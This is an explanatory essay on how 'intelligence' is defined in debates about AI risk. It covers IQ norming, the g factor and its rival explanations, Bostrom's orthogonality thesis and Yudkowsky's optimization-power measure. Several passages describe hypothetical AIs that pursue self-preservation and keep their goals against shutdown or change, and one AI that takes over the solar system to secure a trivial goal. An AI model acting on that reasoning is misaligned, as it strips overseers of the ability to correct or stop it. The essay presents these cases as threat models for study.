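# IQ, the g factor and the ability to steer outcomes: what "intelligence" means in arguments about AI risk

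## Why does it matter what "intelligence" means in arguments about AI risk?

"Intelligence" is a technical term with different meanings in psychology and in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Psychologists measure intelligence with IQ tests, which compare a person's performance on a range of mental tasks with other people's. Writers on AI risk usually mean the ability to bring about outcomes that serve a goal, whatever the goal is and whether a human, an animal or a machine pursues it. They use "superintelligence" to mean a system with far more of this ability than any person.

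The distinction matters because people reason from one meaning to the other. People with higher IQs score somewhat higher, on average, on some measures of cooperation and moral judgement. A superintelligent machine would be more intelligent than any person. Some people therefore conclude that such a machine should be at least as moral as a clever person, and perhaps much more so.

The conclusion follows only if "intelligence" means the same property in both premises. The first premise is based on test scores, while the second is about the power to get things done, which may be a different property. Even if they are the same property, that isn't enough to make the conclusion follow. Horses that pull harder eat more hay, and a lorry pulls harder than any horse, but it doesn't follow that the lorry eats hay. "Pulls harder" means the same thing throughout, but the inference fails because the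 link between strength and hay depends on the horse's body.

Some writers openly draw conclusions about machines' goals from human intelligence. *Solace*, a paper by an AI consultant, starts from the moral sensitivity of exceptionally gifted children, the top one in 10,000 by IQ, and concludes that smarter machines will tend towards kindness and fairness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a more careful version of the argument in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), which he wrote while working on AI safety at OpenAI. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and credits it with wider empathy, the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. In his view, anyone who believes this cannot also believe that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. Aaronson grants that a machine could master all of moral philosophy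 and still care only about making paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals.

His main historical example is the Second World War, in which he says the more moral side attracted the better scientists. This is weak evidence, because he picks the cases and treats Heisenberg and Jordan as exceptions. He also conflates IQ, education and "enlightenment", which are different things even in humans. But the underlying idea is reasonable, since the cleverest beings anyone has met have all been human, and cleverness and decency seem at least somewhat related among humans.

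The usual reply is that the link between intelligence and kindness is a fact about humans. *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the pattern "a contingent fact about us". A machine whose only goal was to build tiny titanium cubes would get better at building them as it got smarter, but it would have no reason to give up that goal for friendship or justice, because doing so would not yield more cubes. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, had already considered three ways intelligence might lead to good behaviour. A machine might find that good behaviour serves its goals, keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each route either insufficient or unlikely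 unless designers deliberately built for it.

Ordinary people seem to side with Aaronson, even when told to use the other definition. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine experiments with 3,895 participants, most of which presented an imaginary AI or person whose intelligence was high, low or suddenly increased. In three of the experiments, they told participants to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. Participants still expected the more intelligent agent to know more about morality, which is reasonable because knowledge helps in pursuing goals. But they also expected it to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. In one of these three experiments, a jump in intelligence raised the expected moral motivation of the AI by about one standard deviation (the usual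 unit of spread among scores) and that of the human by about half as much. In another, which asked directly how much the jump would change the agent, the increases for the AI and the human were nearly equal. These results aren't evidence about machines, but they do suggest that defining intelligence at the start of a text will not stop readers from also applying the everyday meaning.

### The orthogonality thesis

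The philosopher Nick Bostrom challenges this inference with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Money is normally not one, because people want it for what it buys (Dung, *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*). *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the examples of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips that will ever exist. Nothing about such a goal prevents the system from being very good at pursuing it. The thesis's name refers to Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph at right angles, with a possible agent at nearly every point.

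The thesis depends on how Bostrom defines intelligence, the first axis. He means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which he also calls instrumental rationality, and he deliberately chose this over richer notions. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man will choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Monday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man might still plan flawlessly around it, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays. He argues similarly that even if there are moral facts, and even if fully grasping them would move anyone to act on them, an agent might be superb at planning but lack the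 faculty needed to grasp them.

Bostrom defines intelligence this narrowly because, he says, this concept matters most for working out what a system would do. A system may fail every test of wisdom or moral understanding and still be "very powerful and able to exert strong influence on the world". The definition also supports the second half of his argument, that agents with very different final goals would often have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals unchanged. An agent that has been switched off or given new goals will no longer pursue its original one. The better an agent is at finding means to ends, the more reliably it will notice such reasons. A paperclip maximiser would be just as capable even if, as some may object, the English word "intelligent" does not truly apply to it.

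Bostrom qualifies the orthogonality thesis only modestly. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a clever mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay clever for long. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis, even writes in *General purpose intelligence* that it is false "taken literally", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. *Arguing orthogonality published form*, the published version of the same defence, says that "intelligence" carries too many connotations and that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be a better term, but the field kept "intelligence".

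The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy in practice. Many readers take it to say something stronger. In statistics, people often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and on that reading, learning how intelligent an agent is would tell you nothing about what it wants. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes advocates of AI safety for drifting from the possibility claim to this much stronger one. Its author polled forum readers on what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship". In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose mere possibility. The samples are tiny, and the author admits that respondents may have misread the options,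 but the results suggest that the term confuses people who use it regularly.

The essay is right that showing something is possible does almost nothing to show how likely it is. Intelligence and good motives could be separable in principle and still occur together in most of the machines people build, perhaps because developers want them to. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, and attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. So the orthogonality thesis does not refute the inference from clever people being kinder to clever machines probably being kind. That inference needs evidence, and the evidence offered for it comes from IQ tests.

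### IQ, g and what a correlation is

An IQ is a person's score on a battery of mental tests, expressed relative to a reference population. Test makers set the population's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115 and about 2 percent above 130.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as defining words and completing patterns of shapes. Psychologists summarize this tendency with a statistic called the general factor, or g, which they extract from the correlations among test scores in a population. IQ scores estimate where a person stands on g. Researchers still disagree about what causes the tendency.

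A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two quantities go together across a group. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means each quantity predicts the other exactly. It equals the average, across the group, of the product of each person's two scores, with each score measured in standard deviations from its group average.

Take ten people and two tests. On each test, five people score one standard deviation above the average (+1) and five score one below (−1). Suppose that eight of the ten land on the same side of the average both times. Their products are each +1, the other two people's products are each −1, and so

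r = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

The square of r gives the share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in one quantity that the other accounts for. Here r² is 0.36, which we can check with the same ten people. If you knew nothing about them, your best guess for everyone's score on the second test would be the average, and your mean squared error would be 1. If you knew their scores on the first test, your best guess would be 0.6 for the people who did well on it and −0.6 for those who did badly. You would miss by 0.4 eight times and by 1.6 twice, so your mean squared error would be 0.64, which is 36 percent lower.

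Squaring a small correlation makes it much smaller. A correlation of 0.3, which would be a respectable finding in much of psychology, corresponds to 9 percent of the variance. If IQ correlated at 0.3 with some measure of cooperation, and both followed a bell curve, about 74 of every 100 people with an IQ of 130 would be more cooperative than average, compared with 50 of every 100 people overall. That is a real difference, but the other 26 would be less cooperative than average.

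A correlation also describes only the group in which researchers measured it. It can't be calculated for a single mind, and a correlation from a sample of adults doesn't describe minds that could not have been in the sample.

### Three things called intelligence

Much of the confusion comes from a third meaning, between the psychologist's and Bostrom's, so it helps to name all three.

*Relative standing* is where a person falls among other people on mental tests. IQ measures this, and g summarises it. If everyone's mental abilities doubled and test makers recalculated their norms, the average IQ would still be 100 and each person would keep roughly the same score, even though humanity would be far more capable.

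*Shared human capacities* are abilities that nearly all people have and other animals lack or have much less of, such as learning a language, or learning chess, plumbing and tax law in one lifetime with a brain that evolved for none of them. The reference entry *General intelligence*, written for readers of AI safety research, uses the term in this sense. It notes that humans can learn many more domains than chimpanzees can, and states that this is a separate concept from IQ and g. The concepts are separate because g is derived from correlations, which only pick up differences. Sprinters all need lungs, for example, but having lungs doesn't explain why one sprinter beats another. In the same way, a capacity that everyone in the sample has to the same degree cannot contribute to g, however much depends on it.

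*Steering ability* is how well an agent of any kind can push the world towards outcomes it favours. Some writers propose measuring it in bits, according to how improbable the outcome would otherwise have been. Measuring it doesn't require a population of test-takers, and an agent can have it without a human brain. A chess program has it only on a chessboard, and a bacterium that swims towards sugar has a little of it. The mental skill behind it is what Bostrom calls instrumental rationality. The argument for AI risk relies on this sense of "intelligence", because a machine's danger comes from what it can bring about.

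Writing about AI often mixes these meanings. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the case for concern, describes a scenario in which computers gain two points a year on a single scale, passing rats, chimpanzees, "the village idiot" and Einstein, and reach "IQ 340" in 2190. The scenario illustrates a growing ability to steer outcomes, but 340 is meaningless as an IQ. It lies 16 standard deviations above the human average, where a bell curve would put fewer than one person in 10^57, and the reference population doesn't include rats. The same confusion is more serious in the inference about morality, which uses findings about people's relative standing to draw a conclusion about a machine that is very good at steering outcomes.

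These senses of "intelligence" may still be closely connected. Some psychologists now define intelligence in a way that Bostrom could nearly accept. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) describe human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" by perceptual and cognitive means, and they propose a parallel definition for artificial systems. To measure intelligence, however, they replace the novel goal with a novel standardised task that has objectively correct answers. The person taking the test doesn't choose the task and only has to solve it. Only evidence can show whether people who are good at such tasks are also good at getting what they want in situations that have no set answers.

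## What does an IQ score measure, and what is the g factor?

An IQ test is a set of varied short tests. A person might define words, repeat a string of digits backwards, find the piece that completes an abstract pattern, assemble a figure from parts, and search rows of symbols under a time limit. Every question has a correct answer, so each test gives a raw score, such as 41 right out of 60. Some tests, such as vocabulary, obviously draw on language and schooling.

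A raw score means little alone, because 41 out of 60 could be excellent on a hard test and poor on an easy one. Test makers give it a meaning by norming. They administer the battery to a large sample that resembles the population, and they compare each later test-taker with people of the same age in that sample. In the simplest version, they add up a person's results, find the share of the sample with a lower total, and look up the point on a bell curve that has the same share of people below it. If that point lies z standard deviations above the average, then

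IQ = 100 + 15z.

Someone who outscores half the sample has a z-score of 0 and an IQ of 100. Someone who outscores 84 percent has a z-score of 1 and an IQ of 115.

An IQ is a rank within a reference population, though it looks like an amount. The sociologist Linda Gottfredson vigorously defends the tests in *g Theory*, but accepts that because the scores are relative, they don't show what people at a given level can do. A person with an IQ of 150 is not 50 percent more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100. Test makers could have set the average at 0 instead, and then the ratio would be infinite. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the norming procedure stretches everyone's totals to fit a bell curve. Nobody has shown that the two steps represent the same difference in ability.

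The number of people tested also limits how high an IQ score can be measured. In a norming sample of 2,000 people, the top performer has an IQ of about 149, and any higher score is an extrapolation. Gottfredson says that the tests discriminate best between 70 and 130, so psychologists need other instruments for people outside that range. Even if they could rank all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, the top person would have an IQ of about 200. An IQ of 900, which people sometimes attribute to a future superintelligence, doesn't correspond to any rank among people, so it has no more meaning than the IQ of 340 mentioned earlier.

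### Spearman's schoolboys and the one-factor model

People who do well on one test in an IQ battery tend to do well on the others. If they didn't, IQ would be a fairly arbitrary total. The English psychologist Charles Spearman drew attention to this pattern in his 1904 paper *General intelligence*. He studied 22 boys at an English preparatory school who were taking music lessons. He had their exam results in classics, French, English and mathematics, a ranking of their musical talent, and his own measurements of how well they could tell which of two tones was higher. All 15 correlations among these six abilities were positive, from 0.40 to 0.83. Oddly, the boys' ear for pitch correlated more strongly with classics (0.66) than with musical talent (0.40).

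Spearman also noticed that each ability tended to correlate most with classics, less with French, less again with English, and so on in the same order. He concluded that all six abilities drew, to different degrees, on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists now call the pattern of all-positive correlations the positive manifold, and g summarises it.

The simplest version of his idea is a model with one factor. If we express all scores, and g itself, in standard deviations from the average, the model is

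score on a test = loading × g + a part specific to that test.

The loading is the correlation between the test and g. The specific part includes skills that only this test needs, as well as luck on the day, and the model assumes that it is unrelated to g and to the specific parts of the other tests. Since a correlation is the average product of two scores, we can multiply two of these equations together and average over everyone. Every term that contains a specific part averages to zero, the average of g squared is 1, and what remains is

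correlation between two tests = loading of one × loading of the other.

Suppose that four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The model then implies these correlations:

| Test | Loading on g | With vocabulary | With mental rotation | With digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern completion | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Vocabulary | 0.7 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mental rotation | 0.6 | | | 0.30 |
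| Digit span | 0.5 | | | |

In practice, researchers see only the correlations and have to work backwards from them. To check whether one factor is enough, they can divide the four tests into two pairs and multiply the correlations of the pairs. There are three ways to do this, and here the three products, known as tetrads, are 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42. All three equal 0.168, because each is the product of all four loadings. If the tetrads were unequal, no single factor could have produced the table. Researchers can also recover the loadings. For pattern completion, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of its loading, 0.8.

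Squaring a loading gives the share of the test's variance that g accounts for. The squares here are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, which average 0.435, so g accounts for 43.5 percent of the variance in this battery. This is realistic, since the psychologists Kovacs and Conway (2016) report in *Process Overlap Theory* that the usual figure is 40 or 50 percent for diverse tests and large samples. On a typical test, then, g does not account for at least half of the variance in people's scores.

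A total score tracks g more closely than any one test does, because the parts specific to each test tend to cancel out when we add the scores. The unweighted sum of the four scores correlates with g at 0.87. The sum of ten tests that each load on g at 0.65 would correlate with it at 0.94. This is why psychologists often treat IQ and g as nearly interchangeable.

The real tetrads in Spearman's table only come close to equality. For classics, French, English and music, the three products are 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42. With mathematics in place of music, they are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. The table covers only 22 boys, so chance could easily explain the gaps. But Spearman also found that closely related subjects shared something extra. He compared two Latin exams with two French ones and estimated that about a quarter of what each pair had in common was specific to that language.

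### Carroll's three levels

Later researchers found many such clusters. For example, vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone proposed replacing g with a set of independent "primary mental abilities", but these turned out to correlate with each other, so a higher-level general factor could be derived from them.

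In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of hundreds of studies and arranged human abilities in three levels. The lowest level contains narrow abilities, close to particular kinds of test. The middle level has eight broad abilities: fluid ability (solving new problems), crystallised ability (using acquired knowledge and vocabulary), memory, retrieval, visual perception, auditory perception, and two kinds of speed. The top level is g. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, now the standard framework, combines Carroll's levels with Raymond Cattell and John Horn's older theory of fluid and crystallised ability. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g in this model accounts for the correlations among the broad abilities, and it accounts for the correlations among tests only through those abilities.

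In such a model, the correlation between two tests is the product of the loadings along the path that connects them. If vocabulary and reading each load at 0.8 on crystallised ability, they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If crystallised ability loads at 0.8 on g, mental rotation loads at 0.7 on visual perception, and visual perception loads at 0.7 on g, then vocabulary and mental rotation correlate at only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.31.

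The data don't require a model with g at the top. Kovacs and Conway point out that researchers can drop g and let the broad abilities correlate with each other. This model fits at least as well, since the model with g is a more restricted form of it. Leaving g out means the correlations go unexplained, but extracting g doesn't explain them either, because a general factor follows mathematically from any table of positive correlations and only restates them in a compact form.

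### What g cannot detect

If a drug let everyone answer ten more questions correctly on every test, the averages would rise by ten, but each person's distance from the average would stay the same. Correlations depend only on those distances, so the loadings would not change, and g would still account for 43.5 percent of the variance. We could not tell from the factor analysis alone that people had become more capable.

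A population of brilliant clones with identical upbringings would have no g. Only luck would separate their scores, and luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the next, so the correlations between tests would be about zero. Kovacs and Conway make the same point with the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still think but would not have g. Arthur Jensen, the best-known advocate of g in the late twentieth century, agreed on this point, writing that a researcher could discover a mental process by observing one person but would have to observe several to discover a factor.

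The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks AI researchers often miss this. He separates the cognitive abilities that all humans share from the individual differences that IQ researchers study, the first two of the three senses of "intelligence" set out earlier. When psychologists say "general intelligence", they are referring to the differences. In his view, it is a serious misunderstanding of 120 years of research to treat general intelligence as a distinctive mental faculty that humans have and a machine might acquire. He attributes talk of machines with an IQ of 900 to the same confusion.

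Miller is right about what the statistic is, but the differences between people could still have a single source that each person has some amount of. If so, g would reflect something inside individual minds. Whether it does depends on why the tests correlate.

### One cause or many?

Mental tests can all correlate positively without a single ability behind them. The behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer, in Cato Unbound's *The Fundamental Intuition*, calls inferring one from the correlations simply wrong. He imagines two unrelated abilities, h and i, and supposes that every test needs some of each. For example, let four tests load on h at 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and on i at 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. All six correlations are positive, ranging from 0.32 to 0.62, even though no general ability exists. The tetrad test detects this, because the products it compares are 0.38, 0.14 and 0.13, and a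 single factor would make them equal. But other ways of producing the positive manifold can pass even the tetrad test.

Spearman proposed a single cause, which he thought of as mental energy. Jensen suggested the speed of mental operations, and others have proposed brain size, working memory or the efficiency of neural signalling. If one of these explanations is right, g reflects something that every person has in some amount. The clones would all have the same amount, so comparing their scores could not reveal it.

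After a century of research, researchers have not agreed on what the cause is. One of the more promising candidates, the integrity of the brain's white matter, explains about 10 percent of the variance in g. There is also evidence that people don't use a single ability for different tests. Some brain injuries damage spatial ability and spare verbal ability, while others do the reverse, which could not happen if people used the same ability for both. Test scores also rose very unevenly over the twentieth century. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract patterns, but only two or three points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic.

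Defenders of g can reply that the injuries and the score gains affect the broad abilities, not g itself. This reply works better for Jensen's version, in which g is a quality that affects all the abilities, as the voltage of the mains affects every appliance in a house. In that version, damage to one ability is not evidence against a common influence on all of them.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can also arise from many small processes, without any common cause. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 processes that vary independently from person to person, and a test score is the sum of the processes the test uses. If one test uses a random 640 of them and another a random 490, they share about 314. Their correlation is the number of shared processes divided by √(640 × 490), or 314 / 560 = 0.56. This is the correlation between pattern completion and vocabulary in the table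 above. Adding tests that use 360 and 250 processes reproduces the rest of the table, including the equal tetrads.

In Thomson's model, a person's g is the total of all 1,000 processes, much as their wealth is the total of their holdings. Two people can have the same g with few processes in common, and the total is not itself one of the processes involved in thinking. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical demonstration that no statistical method can distinguish this kind of model from one in which g is a single cause.

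Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three other objections to Thomson. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although on his theory they should use few processes. Repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the two tasks should use mostly the same processes. And if every task draws on a wide spread of processes, brain damage should impair everything a little, but its effects are sometimes very specific. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, are not sure that the findings behind these objections are robust. The third objection is also awkward for defenders of g, because the specific effects of brain damage are the main neurological evidence against a single general ability.

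#### Abilities that help each other grow

Thomson's processes overlap in the tests but don't affect one another. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that they do. A better memory helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Language helps thinking, and thinking helps language. The model, called mutualism, borrows its mathematics from ecology, where biologists use it for species that benefit each other. Each ability x grows according to

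dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ,

where a is its speed of growth, K is the limit it would reach alone, and M is how much ability j helps ability i. The first term is ordinary growth that levels off, and the second is help from the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

that is, when each ability equals its own limit plus a contribution from all the others.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every person's 16 limits independently, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely to have a high limit for language. When they set the mutual help to zero, the adult abilities were uncorrelated. When they set it to 0.05 for every pair of abilities, the correlations were all close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The results looked much the same as those of another simulation, in which they set the mutual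 help to zero and correlated the limits to build in a common cause.

If mutualism is right, people can reach a high g in different ways. One simulated person does well because their limit for memory is exceptionally high, another because their limit for language is, and a third because none of their limits is low. In each case the advantage spreads to the other abilities during development. The paper concludes that there need not be a biological quantity that corresponds to g.

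Mutualism, unlike the other theories, predicts that people who are better at one ability will improve more at others. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a test of this prediction on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more on abstract reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning improved more on vocabulary. A mutualism model described the changes better than a model with a single general factor. This is decent evidence, but it covers only two abilities, and the study was observational, so something else might have driven both. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has also objected that the general factor is already stable at the age of three, when abilities should have had little time to strengthen one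 another. Van der Maas and colleagues say that his argument rests on a mistaken premise.

#### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory builds on Thomson's by specifying that the processes tests share are executive ones, which keep attention on the task, hold the goal in mind and block distraction. Tests of every kind require these processes, while verbal and spatial skills matter mostly for verbal and spatial tests. That would explain why repeating digits backwards has a higher g loading than repeating them forwards, since it takes more mental control even though the digits are the same.

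The theory also differs from Thomson's in that strength in one process can't fully make up for weakness in another. As a simplification, let the chance of solving a verbal problem be the chance that the executive processes suffice times the chance that the verbal skills suffice. Someone whose executive processes suffice half the time will solve at most half of the problems on any test, however good their verbal or spatial skills. If they suffice 95 percent of the time, the person's scores will depend almost entirely on the specific skills. Test scores should therefore correlate more strongly among people of low ability than among those of high ability.

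In *What Is IQ?*, Kovacs and Conway (2019) report that correlations between tests weaken as ability rises, so ability looks rather general below an IQ of 100 and quite specific at the highest levels. This should worry anyone who pictures a superintelligence by extrapolating from very clever people, because g describes those people least well.

The executive processes are real capacities inside each person, but the theory treats them as a group of separate processes, not as one general ability. g is then an index, like socioeconomic status. People have high socioeconomic status because they have a high income and a degree, not the other way round. Van der Maas and colleagues contrast such an index with the readings from a set of cheap thermometers, which agree because a real temperature causes them all. On Spearman's view, IQ tests are like the thermometers.

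### The case for g

The best evidence that IQ tests aren't arbitrary is that batteries with a wide enough range of tests produce virtually identical general factors, a finding Kovacs and Conway cite from a 2004 study by Wendy Johnson and colleagues. So g isn't an accident of what a particular test maker chose to include. Critics of a single general ability don't claim that the tests are arbitrary either.

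This also limits Turkheimer's comparison of g to longitude. He says that we need some set of lines to locate places on a map, but people chose the Greenwich meridian rather than discovering it, and other lines would have worked just as well. Yet very different test batteries lead to the same g, whereas two surveyors who had never heard of Greenwich would not draw the same meridian. This agreement doesn't show that g is a single cause, because Thomson's model also predicts it. In that model, two large random samples from the same pool of processes would rank people almost the same way.

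The other main argument is that g predicts many outcomes outside the testing room, including school results, job performance, income and lifespan. Gottfredson adds that when researchers use a broad battery of tests to predict performance, nearly all of its predictive power comes from g. Broad abilities add a little in particular fields, such as spatial ability in the visual arts and the hard sciences, and they matter more in groups that selection has already made similar in g, such as students at elite colleges. She says higher g helps most on complex tasks that people have to do correctly and without help. All this makes g useful whichever explanation of the positive manifold is right, since an index such as socioeconomic status can also predict well.

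The dispute matters more for biological research. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) concludes that if mutualism is correct, there is no point in searching for g in the brain or the genes. Gottfredson disagrees, noting that most of the genetic influence on the broad abilities overlaps with the genetic influence on g. But she doesn't think that g has a location. She says that it involves nearly every feature of the brain and very many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. She calls it "an emergent property of the brain operating as a whole".

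Deary, Cox and Ritchie, replying to Kovacs and Conway, suggest a way to reconcile these positions. The general factor might be an index at the biological level, because many unrelated features of the brain add up to it, but it is probably a real trait at the psychological level, where it influences how a person does on every test. Similarly, a car's top speed depends on its engine, tyres, weight and shape and isn't located in any one of them, but it is a property of the car and affects how the car does in every race.

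## How can the ability to steer outcomes be defined and measured?

IQ tests compare people with one another, so they can't score a chess program, a beaver or the last person on Earth. To measure how well any agent steers outcomes, we need to know what it wants and how likely it was to get that without acting. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* combines these into a simple measure.

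The measure takes three steps. First, rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences. Then find the share of them that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Finally, take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

The score is measured in bits. Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the agent gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

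Each extra bit halves the share, so an outcome that only one in a million would match scores about 20 bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky points out that you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets scores for unrelated tasks be added. If an agent gets a one-in-a-million result on each of two such tasks, the chance of doing both is one in a trillion, and the combined score is about 40 bits.

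Outcomes are rarely equally likely, so in practice we replace the share with the probability that things would have turned out at least this well without the agent's choices. The baseline is the distribution of outcomes we expect without those choices.

A single result is weak evidence of an agent's ability, because the agent may have been lucky. An agent that picks at random among the eight outcomes scores 2 bits or more a quarter of the time, and about 1.1 bits on average. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 comparison of such measures, therefore scores an action by averaging over the outcomes it might lead to.

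An observer usually has to infer what an agent wants, and can inflate the agent's score by choosing the goal after seeing the outcome. If you toss a coin 30 times, you can always imagine a mind that wanted exactly the sequence you got, and that mind would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky proposes that we assume a mind only if doing so shortens our description of what we observe. Writing down the sequence the mind wanted takes as long as writing down the tosses, so the imaginary mind explains nothing. With a chess engine, however, "it is trying to checkmate you" is a short description that lets you predict you will lose, even if you can't predict a single move.

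### The baseline

Suppose a thief opens a safe with a six-digit code on the first attempt. There are a million possible codes, so compared with someone who types one at random, the thief scores log₂(1,000,000) = 19.9 bits. But suppose everyone knows that the owner used a date from the twentieth century, which had 36,525 days. If we compare the thief with someone who types a random date from that century, the same thief opening the same safe scores only log₂(36,525) = 15.2 bits.

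Other baselines are just as defensible:

| Baseline | Chance that the safe opens | Thief's score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Someone types one random code | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| Someone types one random date from the century | 1 in 36,525 | 15.2 |
| Someone types a different code every five seconds for a day | 1 in 58 | 5.9 |
| Someone who knows the code types it | 1 | 0 |

If the baseline is that nobody touches the safe, the safe has almost no chance of opening, so there is no limit to how high the score can be. A score in bits is therefore meaningful only if we state the baseline.

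The measure also doesn't depend on how the agent succeeded. One thief might work out the code from the owner's letters, another might get it from an accomplice, and a third might guess it by luck. All three open the safe, so all three score 19.9 bits against random codes. If the test were repeated over many safes, the lucky thief's average would fall to about 0.00002 bits, but the thief with a reliable accomplice would still average 19.9.

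A reader's comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the everyday example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A measure that counts all possible states of the world equally gives both the same score. Using a realistic baseline correctly gives the desert taco a higher score, but we first have to work out how likely a taco is in each place. The commenter thinks working out those likelihoods is the whole problem, because knowing what would happen by default is close to knowing how hard each task is.

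People also tend to use their own abilities as the baseline without noticing. A solution that is obvious to them seems to take no intelligence, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress. The programs' solutions were far better than chance but worse than those any person would find obvious.

### What the bits leave out

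An outcome can be improbable without being valuable. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later post on the same forum, imagines an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better, and such an AI would be nothing to fear. One reply to the post is that the problem is at fault, since some problems leave little room to improve on a decent solution. That seems right, but it means we can't infer an agent's effect on the world from its optimisation power in bits.

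An agent can also have a huge effect on the world and still get a low score. One reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is for the next toss of a coin not to land heads. It can score at most 1 bit, even if it destroys the coin and then takes over the solar system to make sure the coin is gone. The bits measure only how high the outcome ranks in the agent's own preferences, which here have just two levels, so they leave out side effects that matter far more to everyone else than the coin does.

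The bits don't measure difficulty either. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* compares two puzzles, paraphrased here. In the first, you have to find the 1,000-digit binary number that gives a certain total when added to another number. In the second, you have to find the one setting of 1,000 switches that satisfies a set of logical conditions. A random guess has the same chance in both, so solving either one scores 1,000 bits. But the first only requires subtraction, while nobody knows a method that quickly solves every puzzle of the second kind.

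Yudkowsky accepts that his measure doesn't track difficulty, and thinks it shouldn't, because how hard a problem is depends on who is trying to solve it. Chess might seem trivial to a much more powerful mind. He would measure impressiveness separately, by combining optimization power with facts about how humans search for solutions. Leaving out difficulty is reasonable if we want to know what an agent can bring about, but to predict what it will do on the next problem, we also need to know how it found the last solution.

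### Efficient cross-domain optimization

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more basic objection in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. He asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve improbable goals. For example, a billionaire can have a palace built in a swamp within two years, which almost nobody else could do, even if architects do all the thinking.

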